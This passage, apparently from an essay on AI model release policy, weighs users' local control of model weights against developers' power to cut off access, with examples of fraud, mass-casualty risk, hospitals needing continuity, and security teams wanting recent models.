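Defenders of local control reply that societies accept this about other general tools, including computers, and pursue people who misuse them. An authority can also close the fraudster's bank and email accounts without touching the model. The hospital has no comparable remedy if its service is cut off, because it may then be too late to get a local copy. This argument is strong for fraud, where the police can often act after the first offence, but weak for an attack that could kill thousands of people on the first attempt.

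Users can have continuity without developers publishing every leading model immediately. A hospital that uses AI to summarise notes could probably manage with a model a year behind the best, provided nobody could take it away. Security teams have a stronger case for recent weights, because their attackers may have the newest models.
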